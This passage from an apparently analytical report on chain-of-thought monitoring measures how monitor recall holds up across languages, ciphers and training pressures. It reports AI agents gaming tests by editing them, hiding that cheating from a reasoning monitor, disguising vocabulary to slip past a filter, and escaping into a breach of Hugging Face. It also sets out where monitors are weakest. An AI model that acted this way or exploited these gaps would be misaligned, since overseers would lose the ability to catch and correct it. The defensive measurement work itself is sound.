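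They then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part the lens can express and the rest. The expressible part held only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. The lens therefore picks out information that the model can report, but most of the model's internal activity lies outside what the lens can express.

A readout translates activations into words, and a developer has to check it like any other translation. "Trick" in a readout could mean a plan to deceive someone, a card trick or a clever piece of code. The developer can replace the direction for "trick" with another and see whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the direction matters to the agent's behaviour, but someone would still have to work out what it means.

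The basic lens can also identify only concepts that fit in a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. It could therefore miss concepts in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces, unless the model also represents those concepts through English words. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool that captures the model's reportable thoughts only approximately.

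A word's absence from the lens readout is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" didn't appear in the readout. The word appeared only when they asked the model when the events took place. Similarly, an agent could act on the fact that nobody is checking the log, even if no word for that fact appears in the readout.

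## Keeping the overseen system in a language the monitor can read

A developer who can influence how the overseen system writes could keep its reasoning in a language the monitor reads well, and so may not need a translator, a decoder or a probe. The developer could ask for that language in the prompt, fine-tune the system on reasoning written in it, reward the system for using it, or discard responses in any other language.

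### Instructions and fine-tuning

Instructions are very easy to add, but models often have trouble following instructions about their own reasoning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tested this in Greek in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, using open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. They counted a chain of thought as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek, ignoring code and formulas.

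By default, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 never reasoned entirely in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. Only 4% of its chains of thought on Greek questions were purely English, and most mixed the two languages. When told to reason in Greek, it still used English 72% of the time and a mixture the rest of the time. When told to reason in English, it always did. An English monitor therefore suits this model well, as long as the model is instructed to reason in English.

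The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 59,000 examples of reasoning in Greek. Nearly all were synthetic. A language model solved each problem from scratch in Greek, and the researchers kept only solutions that reached the known answer. After this training, Qwen reasoned in Greek on about 98% of Greek questions, but it ignored all 1,000 requests to reason about them in English.

To fix this, they paired Greek problems and reasoning with the English originals, and filtered out examples that switched between languages. All four models trained this way reasoned in the language of the question at least 97% of the time. The table shows how often the models obeyed an instruction to use the other language.

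| Fine-tuned model | Greek question, told to reason in English | English question, told to reason in Greek |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.5% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 44.8% | 83.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0% | 92.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0% | 87.5% |

The models had the same training recipe, so a developer can't tell from the recipe whether a model will switch to English when a monitor needs it to. Pairing the languages didn't always help. After the earlier, Greek-only training, GPT-OSS had used English 95% of the time when instructed to.

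A company that fine-tunes an open model for Greek users could make its reasoning unreadable to a monitor that worked well on the original. Presumably the same method could keep a model reasoning in English, which would suit most monitors better, but the study didn't test this.

### The cost of reasoning in another language

Requiring a model to reason in English usually reduces its accuracy only a little, because most models already reason best in English, but requiring another language can reduce it a lot. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) gave models maths problems in nine languages and had them reason either in English or in the language of the problem. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, which they had fine-tuned on 20,000 examples of English reasoning. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and AIME is a harder competition.

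| Language of the problem | MATH-500, reasoning in English | MATH-500, reasoning in that language | AIME, reasoning in English | AIME, reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% | 45.7% | 31.0% |
| Chinese | 96.0% | 70.6% | 43.0% | 24.3% |
| Thai | 91.6% | 77.4% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 3.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% | 24.7% | 0.3% |

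The model solved 90% of the Telugu problems in MATH-500 when it reasoned in English, so it understood most of them, but it had trouble sustaining a long argument in Telugu. Larger models didn't solve this. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 32-billion-parameter version reasoning in any of the nine languages did no better than the 7-billion-parameter version working entirely in English.

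Fine-tuning a model on reasoning in the target language reduces the performance loss from making it reason in that language. Barua and colleagues found that machine-translated English reasoning made better training data than reasoning that a large model had written directly in the target language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos instead used reasoning written directly in the target language, because they found that translators turned reasoning into tidy summaries. The two studies used different languages, models and tests, so they don't settle which method is better.

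In the Greek study, a fine-tuned model's scores differed by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points between reasoning in Greek and reasoning in English when the researchers kept the questions and the answer language the same. An initial comparison had shown the model doing 17.5 points worse on Greek questions than on English ones, but the English questions were an easier mix. The model had learned from many Greek examples, and the questions were mostly easier than AIME problems, which probably explains why the 1.4-point difference is so much smaller than the one Barua and colleagues found.

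Fine-tuning may still have lowered accuracy. The paired version of Qwen scored 73.7% on 5,156 Greek questions, compared with 80.6% for the original. However, 24% of the paired version's responses lacked the required answer line. On maths questions where both models gave their answer in the requested form, they scored about the same, at 95.8% and 96.0%.

These scores also vary by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the added parameters and the order of the examples. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, while the reasoning stayed almost entirely in Greek each time. The 6.9-point drop after fine-tuning is smaller than this range, so one run isn't enough to tell whether the training method caused it. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

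To have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ points between two training methods, a developer needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With the study's estimate of 4.4 points, detecting a 7-point cost takes about 9 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point cost takes about 102. A developer who compares one run of each could easily miss a small cost of keeping a model in one language, or find one that doesn't exist.

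### Rewarding a consistent language

DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language when it trained R1, to reduce the language mixing it had found in R1-Zero. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it then added this term to the reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

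The new term breaks the tie between languages that work equally well. Suppose a model reasons in English with probability q and otherwise in an even mixture of English and Chinese, and is right 90% of the time either way. If a correct answer earns 1, its average reward is

0.9 + q + 0.5(1 − q) = 1.4 + 0.5q

which is highest when the model always uses English. The term is also strong at this weight. A 10-point drop in the share of English words costs the model as much as a 10-point drop in accuracy, so training could favour English even if the mixture gave somewhat better answers.

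DeepSeek measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Without the language reward, the model's reasoning became steadily less consistent in its language as training went on. With the reward, consistency remained stable, maths results were about the same and coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the weaker coding results because people preferred the more readable output. The result dates from January 2025 and comes from a much smaller model than R1.

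Later results suggest that a language reward can work with almost no loss of accuracy, and that it isn't always necessary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a reward for accuracy alone destroyed language consistency in small models, and a language reward restored it without reducing accuracy. In their own experiment, they trained the fine-tuned Qwen model further with reinforcement learning, with and without a language reward. It reasoned in Greek on 98.0% of Greek questions with the reward and 98.2% without it, and accuracy was 77.2% in both cases. They ran each version only once, on 2,000 prompts with eight attempts at each, so a longer run might still have caused drift.

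They also rewarded the model for obeying instructions about its reasoning language. Its compliance with requests to reason in English on Greek questions rose from 44.8% to 53.9%, while a control run with random rewards stayed at 44.1%. The gain was smaller than the 15 points they had set in advance as the threshold for showing that the skill was trainable.

A word count doesn't measure whether the text means anything. Repeated nonsense such as o3's "disclaim disclaim" would score as perfect English, and so would "watchers" used in a private sense. A draft of Kirouane and Petrocheilos' reward gave the maximum score to fluent Greek that contained no calculation. They caught this before training and required the reasoning to include an intermediate value. The measure is also harder to apply to languages that share an alphabet, such as English and Spanish, and to agents whose reasoning is full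 of file names and commands.

### Rejecting unreadable samples

A developer can also, without changing training, discard any response whose reasoning is in the wrong language and try again. If each attempt is in English with probability c, the system needs an average of 1/c attempts. The average is about 2.2 for the fine-tuned Qwen model when it is told to use English on Greek questions. The method fails on the Nemotron models, which never complied with the instruction.

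For an agent, the check has to happen before each action, because generating new reasoning doesn't restore a deleted file. Discarding responses doesn't make the model less likely to produce them again. But if the developer later fine-tunes the model on the accepted responses, this also trains it on their style.

### Greek for the user, English for the monitor

A user in Greece may want to check the reasoning behind a medical answer or find the step where a calculation went wrong. Barua and colleagues point out that this is harder when the reasoning is in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose company released the fine-tuned models, treat reasoning that a Greek user can't read as a defect. However, reasoning in English would be better for a monitor that reads English best.

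Greek reasoning also changes the cost of monitoring. Each Greek word took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens as an English word in these models. GPT-OSS therefore used a median of 640 tokens after fine-tuning, up from 396. Qwen dropped from 1,788 tokens to 586 because its reasoning became much shorter. Shorter reasoning costs less to monitor but may leave the monitor with less evidence.

The system could reason in English while a separate model writes a Greek summary for the user. Baker and colleagues also recommend separate summaries, but their reason is that developers then have less need to train the reasoning itself to be presentable. Users who already see only a summary lose nothing if it is written in Greek. With an open model, users would lose direct access to the reasoning and have to trust the summary.

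The better choice depends on what the system can do. For an agent that can move money or delete files, a missed violation is usually worse than a clumsy explanation, so English reasoning with a Greek summary makes more sense. For a tutor that only answers questions, the user's ability to follow each step may matter more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos didn't compare their models with an English-reasoning model whose reasoning was translated for the user. They also measured readability mainly by counting Greek letters and didn't check whether Greek speakers could follow the reasoning.

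### When rewards teach a model to hide

The main objection to shaping a model's reasoning is that the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Baker and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an agent that had to make failing software tests pass. The agent was instructed not to edit the tests, but it was able to. A GPT-4o monitor read only the agent's chain of thought.

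An agent rewarded for passing tests learned to cheat, but it usually wrote down its plan first. Halfway through training, the monitor caught nearly all the cheating. The researchers then trained another agent that earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. This agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. The agent's reasoning described sensible checks and possible fixes before it edited the test.

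Early in training, the agent trained with the monitor's verdict solved more tasks honestly than the one trained without it, and cheated no more often. The researchers could tell when this changed because they checked for cheating independently, by restoring the original tests and rerunning them. A developer without such a check might see the number of alarms fall and conclude that the agent had improved.

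Using the monitor only to reject finished responses avoids training the agent to evade it, but any cheating the monitor misses still gets through. If 200 of 1,000 responses involve cheating and the monitor flags 180 of those 200, the 820 that pass still include 20 that involve cheating. Baker and colleagues also found that midway through training, the ordinary agent cheated so much and so openly that it often couldn't produce an acceptable response in 32 attempts.

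Rewarding an agent only for the language it writes in doesn't create the same direct incentive to hide its intent as a reward that includes the monitor's verdict. Suppose an agent edits a test after writing either "I'll make this test always pass" or "I'll check this function again." Both sentences are entirely in English, so a reward based on the share of English words scores them equally. A reward that includes the monitor's verdict favours the second, because it doesn't reveal the purpose of the edit.

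A language reward could still make monitoring harder. If a model reasons better in a mixture of languages, it might do that part of its reasoning without writing it down and fill the text with acceptable English. A developer might also replace the word count, which misses a lot of nonsense, with a language model that grades clarity. Because that grader reads the content, it might give a lower score to reasoning that openly describes cheating, which would again give the model an incentive to hide it.

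R1 is poor evidence on this question because its training combined both kinds of pressure. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the safety reward model graded the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness one graded only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Neither DeepSeek's test of its language reward nor the Greek study measured whether a monitor caught less misbehaviour afterwards. A direct test could repeat the experiment by Baker and colleagues with a word count in place of the monitor's verdict. For now, the argument that a language reward is safer rests mostly on what the reward measures. Bakker and Anwar's training method showed that rewards on reasoning don't always harm monitoring.

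### Reasoning graded by accident

Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the language models grading responses during reinforcement learning could see the chain of thought in part of the training of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the findings, a draft of which OpenAI shared with outside researchers. OpenAI found the problem when it ran a new system for detecting such grading on earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. A similar mistake at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of the attempts for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

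OpenAI concluded that the grading probably did little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' results on the monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got similar results, but didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately rewarded particular changes to the reasoning, such as sounding more confident, and found that comparable amounts of training didn't cause substantial changes.

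Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to show up in average scores. But a large training run might include enough of them to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind. If it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out, but developers would have lost an early warning about its goals.

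The reviewer's assessment also depends on trusting OpenAI, which didn't share the evidence for some of its claims. For example, outsiders need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used to estimate how much pressure the graders exerted, but that information is commercially sensitive.

Deliberate training may have affected the reasoning more than this accident did. The reviewer notes that rewards on final answers can also change the reasoning, and that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the output of older ones. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's readable reasoning could therefore teach it to omit whatever the older model had learned to omit.

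## Measuring coverage across languages and encodings

The developer has to measure a monitor's recall separately for each form of text that the overseen system might write. If most of the test cases are in English, a single recall figure doesn't show what the monitor would catch in other languages. Rewarding a model for reasoning in English makes those languages rarer, but it doesn't show what the monitor would catch in them either.

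### What the system can write

Testing only the languages that users write in can miss others that a system produces, because it can switch languages without being asked. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes responded in Russian spontaneously during an audit before its release. A test plan based on what English-speaking users write would have left Russian out. A tool that turns a model's internal activations into written explanations helped trace the behavior to malformed fine-tuning data.

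A developer can start the list by running a language identifier over the system's reasoning, messages and code from training, tests and everyday use. This finds only what the system has already written. To learn what else it could write, the developer can give it ordinary tasks, tell it to reason in each candidate language or notation, and compare the results. If the system solves 80% of the tasks in English, 75% in Swahili and 5% in a cipher, it could do most of its work in Swahili but little in the cipher, though it might still manage a short message in it.

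A system may also ignore the instruction, but that doesn't prove it lacks the ability. Qwen3.6 never reasoned entirely in Greek until Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned it, after which it did so almost every time. The developer therefore has to update the list after each round of training.

### From a list to coverage cells

A coverage cell is one combination of language or encoding, type of text and type of misbehaviour. "Swahili, chain of thought, editing the tests" is one cell, and "Swahili, message to a user, lying about finished work" is another. Twenty languages, each written in five ways (such as ordinary spelling, Latin letters, shorthand and two ciphers), give 100 combinations. With three types of text and four types of misbehaviour, that makes 1,200 cells. A few are empty because, for example, rot13 leaves Chinese characters unchanged.

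Recall can be compared across combinations of language and encoding only at a stated false-positive rate. The developer can keep the monitor's current threshold, which shows what it catches today, or set a separate threshold for each combination so that the monitor always flags, say, 1% of harmless texts. If recall in Swahili is low at the current threshold but normal at the separate one, the monitor only needs a different threshold for Swahili. Confirming a 1% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless texts per combination, but these are much easier to collect than harmful ones.

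The harmless texts should resemble the text the monitor normally processes. Guan and colleagues note that researchers often set the threshold on neutral data, such as ordinary production traffic, before reporting recall. They didn't do this in their own tests, and they expect their monitors to raise fewer false alarms in production than the tests suggest.

With invented figures, part of a coverage report might look like this, with every row at a 1% false-positive rate.

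| Language of reasoning that accompanies edited tests | Bad cases caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 226 of 246 | 92% | 88–95% |
| Greek | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| Swahili | 98 of 246 | 40% | 34–46% |
| Greek and English mixed | None tested | Unknown | – |

Given the interval, the Greek result could come from either a good monitor or a mediocre one. The empty row also belongs in the report, because a model like Qwen3.6 mixes the two languages by default.

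### Averages and worst cells

Suppose 97% of traffic is in English, where the monitor's recall is 92%, and 3% is in other languages, where it is 40%. The traffic-weighted recall is

0.97 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.904

The monitor will catch 90.4% of bad transcripts if misbehaviour is spread across languages in the same way as ordinary traffic. Recall falls to 40% for a system that can choose its language and has a reason to avoid the monitor. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 disguised their vocabulary to get past an imagined keyword filter, which shows that a model may make this kind of choice.

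A developer who tries to maximise the weighted score will also spend effort in the wrong place. Raising recall in English from 92% to 94% adds 1.9 points to the average, whereas doubling recall in the other languages, from 40% to 80%, adds only 1.2.

The worst-cell score is the recall in whichever cell the monitor does worst. The two scores can rank monitors in opposite orders.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
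|---|---|---|
| Recall in English | 92% | 88% |
| Recall in other languages | 40% | 75% |
| Traffic-weighted recall | 90.4% | 87.6% |
| Worst-cell recall | 40% | 75% |

If s is the share of bad transcripts in other languages, monitor A catches a fraction 0.92 − 0.52s of all bad transcripts and monitor B catches 0.88 − 0.13s. B is better once s exceeds about 10%. Only 3% of traffic is in other languages, but their share of misbehaviour could be much higher, either because the system chooses those languages or because it misunderstands its instructions in them.

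The worst-cell score can be low just by chance. If the monitor's true recall were 80% in each of 100 cells, the lowest measured recall would typically be about 74% with 246 bad cases per cell, and about 55% with 20. With only 20, the developer might work for weeks to repair a language that has nothing wrong with it. Retesting the lowest cells on fresh cases solves this problem.

Very low monitor recall matters less in a language or encoding in which the system can hardly function. If the system solves only 5% of tasks when it reasons in a cipher, the developer should report that figure next to the monitor's recall, so that readers don't focus on the cipher over a language in which the system works well.

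### How many bad cases a test needs

To measure a recall of p to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

bad cases. For a recall of 80% and an interval of plus or minus 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. Twenty languages in five written forms would need 24,600 cases, and all 1,200 cells would need about 295,000. If a native speaker took ten minutes to check each case, even the smaller set would take 4,100 hours.

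The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Developers often stretch a small number of scenarios into many test cases, as in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, where 1,220 steps came from 58 requests. If each scenario supplies m cases and the monitor's results on them have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 246 cases from 41 scenarios, six each, and a correlation of 0.5 between cases from the same scenario, the effective number of cases is about 70, and the interval widens from 5 points either side to more than 9. Guan and colleagues allow for this with a two-level bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a random set of problems, then a random set of the model's attempts at each one, and measure how much the score varies between draws. Translating one scenario into 20 languages also gives 20 related results. Using the same scenarios in every language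 makes the languages easier to compare, but it doesn't broaden the set of scenarios.

Pooling similar cells saves cases. A developer could test Danish, Norwegian and Swedish together with 246 cases instead of 738. But if recall were 90% in two of them and 45% in the third, the pooled figure of 75% would hide the weak one. A compromise is to combine each cell's own result with the average for its group, giving the cell more weight the more cases it has:

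estimate = w × (cell's recall) + (1 − w) × (group's recall), where w = n / (n + k)

The constant k depends on how much cells in the group usually differ. If their true recalls have a standard deviation of 10 points around 80%, k is 16. A cell with 20 cases and a measured recall of 60% then gets an estimate of 69%. On average, this estimate is more accurate than the raw 60%, but it makes an exceptionally weak cell look better than it is, so it is better for deciding where to test next than for declaring a language safe.

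Another way to reduce the number of cases is to test all 20 languages in ordinary spelling, and the other four written forms only in English. That takes 24 combinations instead of 100, or about 5,900 cases. The developer can then predict the rest by assuming that each change of language or written form multiplies the odds of detection by a fixed amount. If recall is 92% in plain English, 70% in plain Swahili and 60% in enciphered English, the odds are 11.5, 2.33 and 1.5. The predicted odds for enciphered Swahili are 2.33 × 1.5 / 11.5 = 0.30, a recall of about 23%. The true recall may be even lower, because a monitor that decodes a cipher by guessing familiar English words may not be able to do the same in Swahili. The developer should therefore test a few of the predicted combinations.

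Testing can also proceed in stages. A first stage with 30 cases in each of 100 cells requires 3,000 cases. If the monitor catches 12 of the 30 in one cell, the interval runs from 25% to 58%, which rules out a recall of 80%, so repairs can start. Another 216 cases in that cell would only measure the failure more precisely. If the developer then brings 20 promising but uncertain cells up to 246 cases each, the total is 7,320.

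The developer should start with cells where the system works well, the monitor is likely to have trouble reading the text, and the possible harm is serious. For an agent that can move money, fluent Swahili reasoning about a bank transfer should come before an enciphered message about a restaurant booking.

### Translated and natively written tests

Translating English cases is the cheapest way to get test data in 20 languages, but the translator's mistakes end up in the test, including changes that make a harmful text harmless. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA tried to keep such mistakes out of a collection of 386,661 labelled examples in nine languages, used for both training and testing.

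Joshi and colleagues first had a language model separate culturally specific examples from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house. Another model adapted the cultural examples to each target culture in English, changing names, food, festivals and other references. Because these changes could affect whether a text was harmful, they had four models vote on the label again and kept an example only if a majority agreed with its original label. They then used Google Translate to translate the examples into the other eight languages, partly because, unlike language models, it didn't refuse to translate harmful ones.

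In their last check, Joshi and colleagues translate Google's version back into English and have an English guard model label both the original and the back-translation. They drop the example if the labels differ. A separate model also scores the translation's fluency and accuracy, but the passing mark is low because they consider a changed label worse than a small change in meaning.

The label check is easy to extend because it needs no model that understands the target language, but for the same reason it can miss bad translations. Stilted Thai that no Thai speaker would write can become perfect English when translated back. If the guard wrongly labels a veiled threat safe in the original, it will probably do the same with the back-translation, and the labels will match. Joshi and colleagues also note that an error in the back-translation can remove an example whose first translation was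 fine.

Such losses could make a test too easy, because translation is more likely to distort indirect wording. Suppose a set contains 700 blunt cases, where the monitor's recall is 90%, and 300 indirect ones, where it is 50%. The monitor's overall recall is 78%. If the check keeps 95% of the blunt cases and 60% of the indirect ones, measured recall rises to 81.5% with no change in the monitor.

Cultural adaptation seems to have helped the guard model a little. A version trained on adapted examples averaged 82.8 across eight test sets, compared with 81.7 for one trained on plain translations. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign of good cultural relevance. However, the adapting model sometimes made only superficial changes or returned the text unchanged. Because the adaptation was done in English, it didn't cover differences in language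 use, such as slang.

The choice of test set can affect a monitor's score more than the language does. In one comparison, Llama Guard 3 scored 40.8 on XSafety and 80.9 on Aya Red-teaming, two multilingual safety tests. A developer who measured Swahili on one and Greek on the other could mistake the difference between the tests for a language gap. Each language and encoding in a comparison therefore needs test cases of the same kind and difficulty.

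Du and colleagues found that the easy style of machine translation raised models' accuracy. Cases written by native speakers avoid this problem but cost more. A developer could use translated cases to screen all the cells, then pay native speakers to write new cases for the riskiest ones. If recall in Swahili were 75% on translated cases and 60% on native ones, the developer would have a rough idea of how much translated cases overstate recall in similar languages.

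An overseen agent can generate the monitor's test data itself. Some tests identify misbehaviour from its result. Guan and colleagues used one group of coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly, so if the software tests pass, the model must have cheated. That label is just as valid when the model reasons in Swahili, and nobody has to read Swahili to assign it. A developer could run the same tasks in each language and collect reasoning written in that language rather than translated into it. But the model would have to cheat often enough in every language to supply the cases, and the impossible tasks cover only one kind of misbehaviour.

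### Applying the monitorability score to languages

To compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a monitorability score, which multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases cleared. This score would suit comparisons between languages better than F1, which changes with the proportion of bad cases. For example, a monitor that catches 99% of bad cases and clears 99% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.99 if half the cases are bad, but 0.66 if only 1% are, because half its alarms are then false. Its monitorability score is 0.98 in both situations. A model may cheat at different rates in different languages, and F1 would then differ between them even if the monitor worked equally well in each.

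F1 can also be high for a useless monitor. If 90% of the cases are bad, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95 but a monitorability score of zero. Random guessing with even odds gives a monitorability score of 0.25.

Hint tests need an adjustment, because a model may choose the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time with no hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must therefore be responsible for at least

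(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%

of the hinted answers. A monitor that attributes at least 71% of them to the hint gets full marks for recall, while one that attributes 60% gets 0.60 / 0.71, or 0.85. The standard is lenient. In this example, the model actually followed the hint in 94% of those cases, and the rest were lucky guesses.

This adjustment would be useful in low-resource languages, where accidental matches may have inflated the failure rates that Onyame and colleagues reported. Comparing the results with those for the same questions, asked in the same language without a hint, would remove most of that error.

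Guan and colleagues group their tests by method and by the kind of behaviour involved, but not by language. One test encodes a hint in the prompt, but the model can still reason in plain English. All their monitors were OpenAI models. They acknowledge that such monitors may find other OpenAI models easier to read because they share habits of expression, so a monitor from another company might score lower on a private idiom.

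The score also gives recall and false alarms equal weight. A monitor with 72% recall and no false alarms scores 0.72, as does one that has 90% recall but flags 20% of harmless transcripts. With a million harmless transcripts a day, the second monitor would raise 200,000 false alarms. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore more useful for a coverage table, while the combined score works better for tracking a language from one model to the next.

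### Legibility to a weaker reader

A monitor may miss misbehaviour in Swahili because it can't follow the text or because it misjudges what it reads. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, offer a way to measure the first problem separately. They give a small model the beginning of a larger model's reasoning and test whether it can solve the problem from there. They repeat this with longer portions and average the small model's accuracy. If it is right 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time at five successive points, the reasoning scores 60%. A second score measures whether the help is spread evenly through the text or concentrated in a few places.

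The test covered 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition maths, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. The two small readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, ranked the 12 models in a similar order. Unlike the disputed illegibility scores for DeepSeek-R1, the test doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of what looks readable.

More accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful to the small readers, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems but ranked 11th of 12 on the main legibility score. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were large exceptions. They tied for third place in accuracy and ranked first and third, respectively, on the legibility score.

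A small reader could do well only because the answer appears early in the reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the text before the answer first appeared, the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. But the test included only problems that all the large models had solved, so it measures whether a weak reader can follow correct reasoning, which is a different skill from recognising a cheat. The scores gave some indication of how well weak monitors could check maths and logic, but less of one for science questions that depend on facts.

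To use the method across languages, a developer could have one model solve the same problems in English and Swahili, then measure how often the monitor's base model solves them when given each set of reasoning and when given none. If Swahili reasoning raised the base model's accuracy from 20% to 30%, while English reasoning raised it to 70%, then either the base model reads Swahili badly or the Swahili reasoning leaves out more. Translating the Swahili into English with a good translator and repeating the test would help distinguish these explanations.

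Roytburg and colleagues compare models, tasks and small readers using three sets of problems in English. Nobody seems to have published their score or the monitorability score by language.

### Measuring live traffic

Tests prepared in advance can't include a notation that the system hasn't invented yet. A developer can watch for new notations by running a language identifier on the system's text and recording the daily share that is in each language, in a mixture of languages, or unrecognised. Reasoning, messages and code need separate counts, because file names and commands confuse language identifiers.

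If 200 of 100,000 daily passages normally go unidentified, chance alone would rarely move the count outside about 172 to 228. A rise to 300 is therefore worth investigating, even though it is only 0.3% of passages. The cause might be a new group of users, a faulty update to the system or a change in its reasoning.

To find out what the monitor misses, someone has to review traffic it didn't flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists automated investigation as a fourth layer, after the probes, the reviewing model and the investigating agent. In that layer, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the system checks transcripts from sensitive work against network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. These checks could catch some behaviour whatever language the agent wrote in.

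OpenAI does a form of this review when it passes on a random 5% of the traffic its probes have cleared. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does this because it is still testing whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that internal coding traffic and the largest reinforcement learning runs go straight to the reviewing model. The sample therefore applies only to other traffic.

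A uniform sample reveals little about rare languages. Suppose the first screen clears a million transcripts a month, of which 1,000 are in Gaelic and 10 of those are bad. A 5% sample includes 50,000 transcripts, but only about 50 in Gaelic, and the chance that it contains even one of the 10 is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Reviewing half the Gaelic transcripts instead would raise the chance to 99.9%. It would add only about 450 reviews, less than 1% of the total.

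The sample can also give a rough estimate of recall on real misbehaviour. Suppose the screen correctly flags 80 bad transcripts in one language, and a 5% review of the rest finds 3 more. Each of the 3 stands for 20 bad transcripts, so the screen probably missed about 60, and its recall was 80 / 140, or 57%. Because this estimate is based on only 3 cases, recall could be anywhere from about 31% to 87%. Several months of data would narrow the range if the system and the monitor didn't change during that time.

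These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every bad transcript it sees. If the reviewing model reads Gaelic as badly as the first screen does, it will miss the same cases and recall will appear high. A speaker of each language should therefore check some of the text sampled in it. Even in English, the reviewer needs more than one transcript to spot some problems, such as Astra's poor work on safety research, which thezvi recounts.

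OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents' actual breach of Hugging Face. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent check of this result. A developer could adapt the method to test languages by translating the agents' reasoning and messages, replaying the same actions and measuring how much later the alarm comes. If it came hardly any later in Swahili, the monitor would probably be relying on the actions.

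Measuring coverage on live traffic has limits that more sampling won't remove. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that the company's internal traffic reflects how its own researchers work. That traffic may contain few of the languages its customers use. The same post describes agents that modify tasks to look for misbehaviour and adjust their next attempt based on what they find. Developers could have these agents vary the language too, which might reveal areas of weak coverage that nobody had thought to list.

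### What developers disclose

OpenAI describes its monitoring mainly by type of work. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitoring covers all internal coding traffic and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A Swahili transcript from one of those runs would therefore reach a monitor, but OpenAI's description doesn't include how likely the monitor is to interpret it correctly.

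According to OpenAI's summary, the system cards for GPT-6.2 group alignment tests by type of failure, such as getting around restrictions, misleading users or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. The summary doesn't mention language. The earlier card for GPT-5.3-Codex did report the share of reasoning in non-Latin scripts. This figure shows that the model sometimes reasons in languages other than English, but an outsider would also need the monitor's recall on those passages to know whether that matters.

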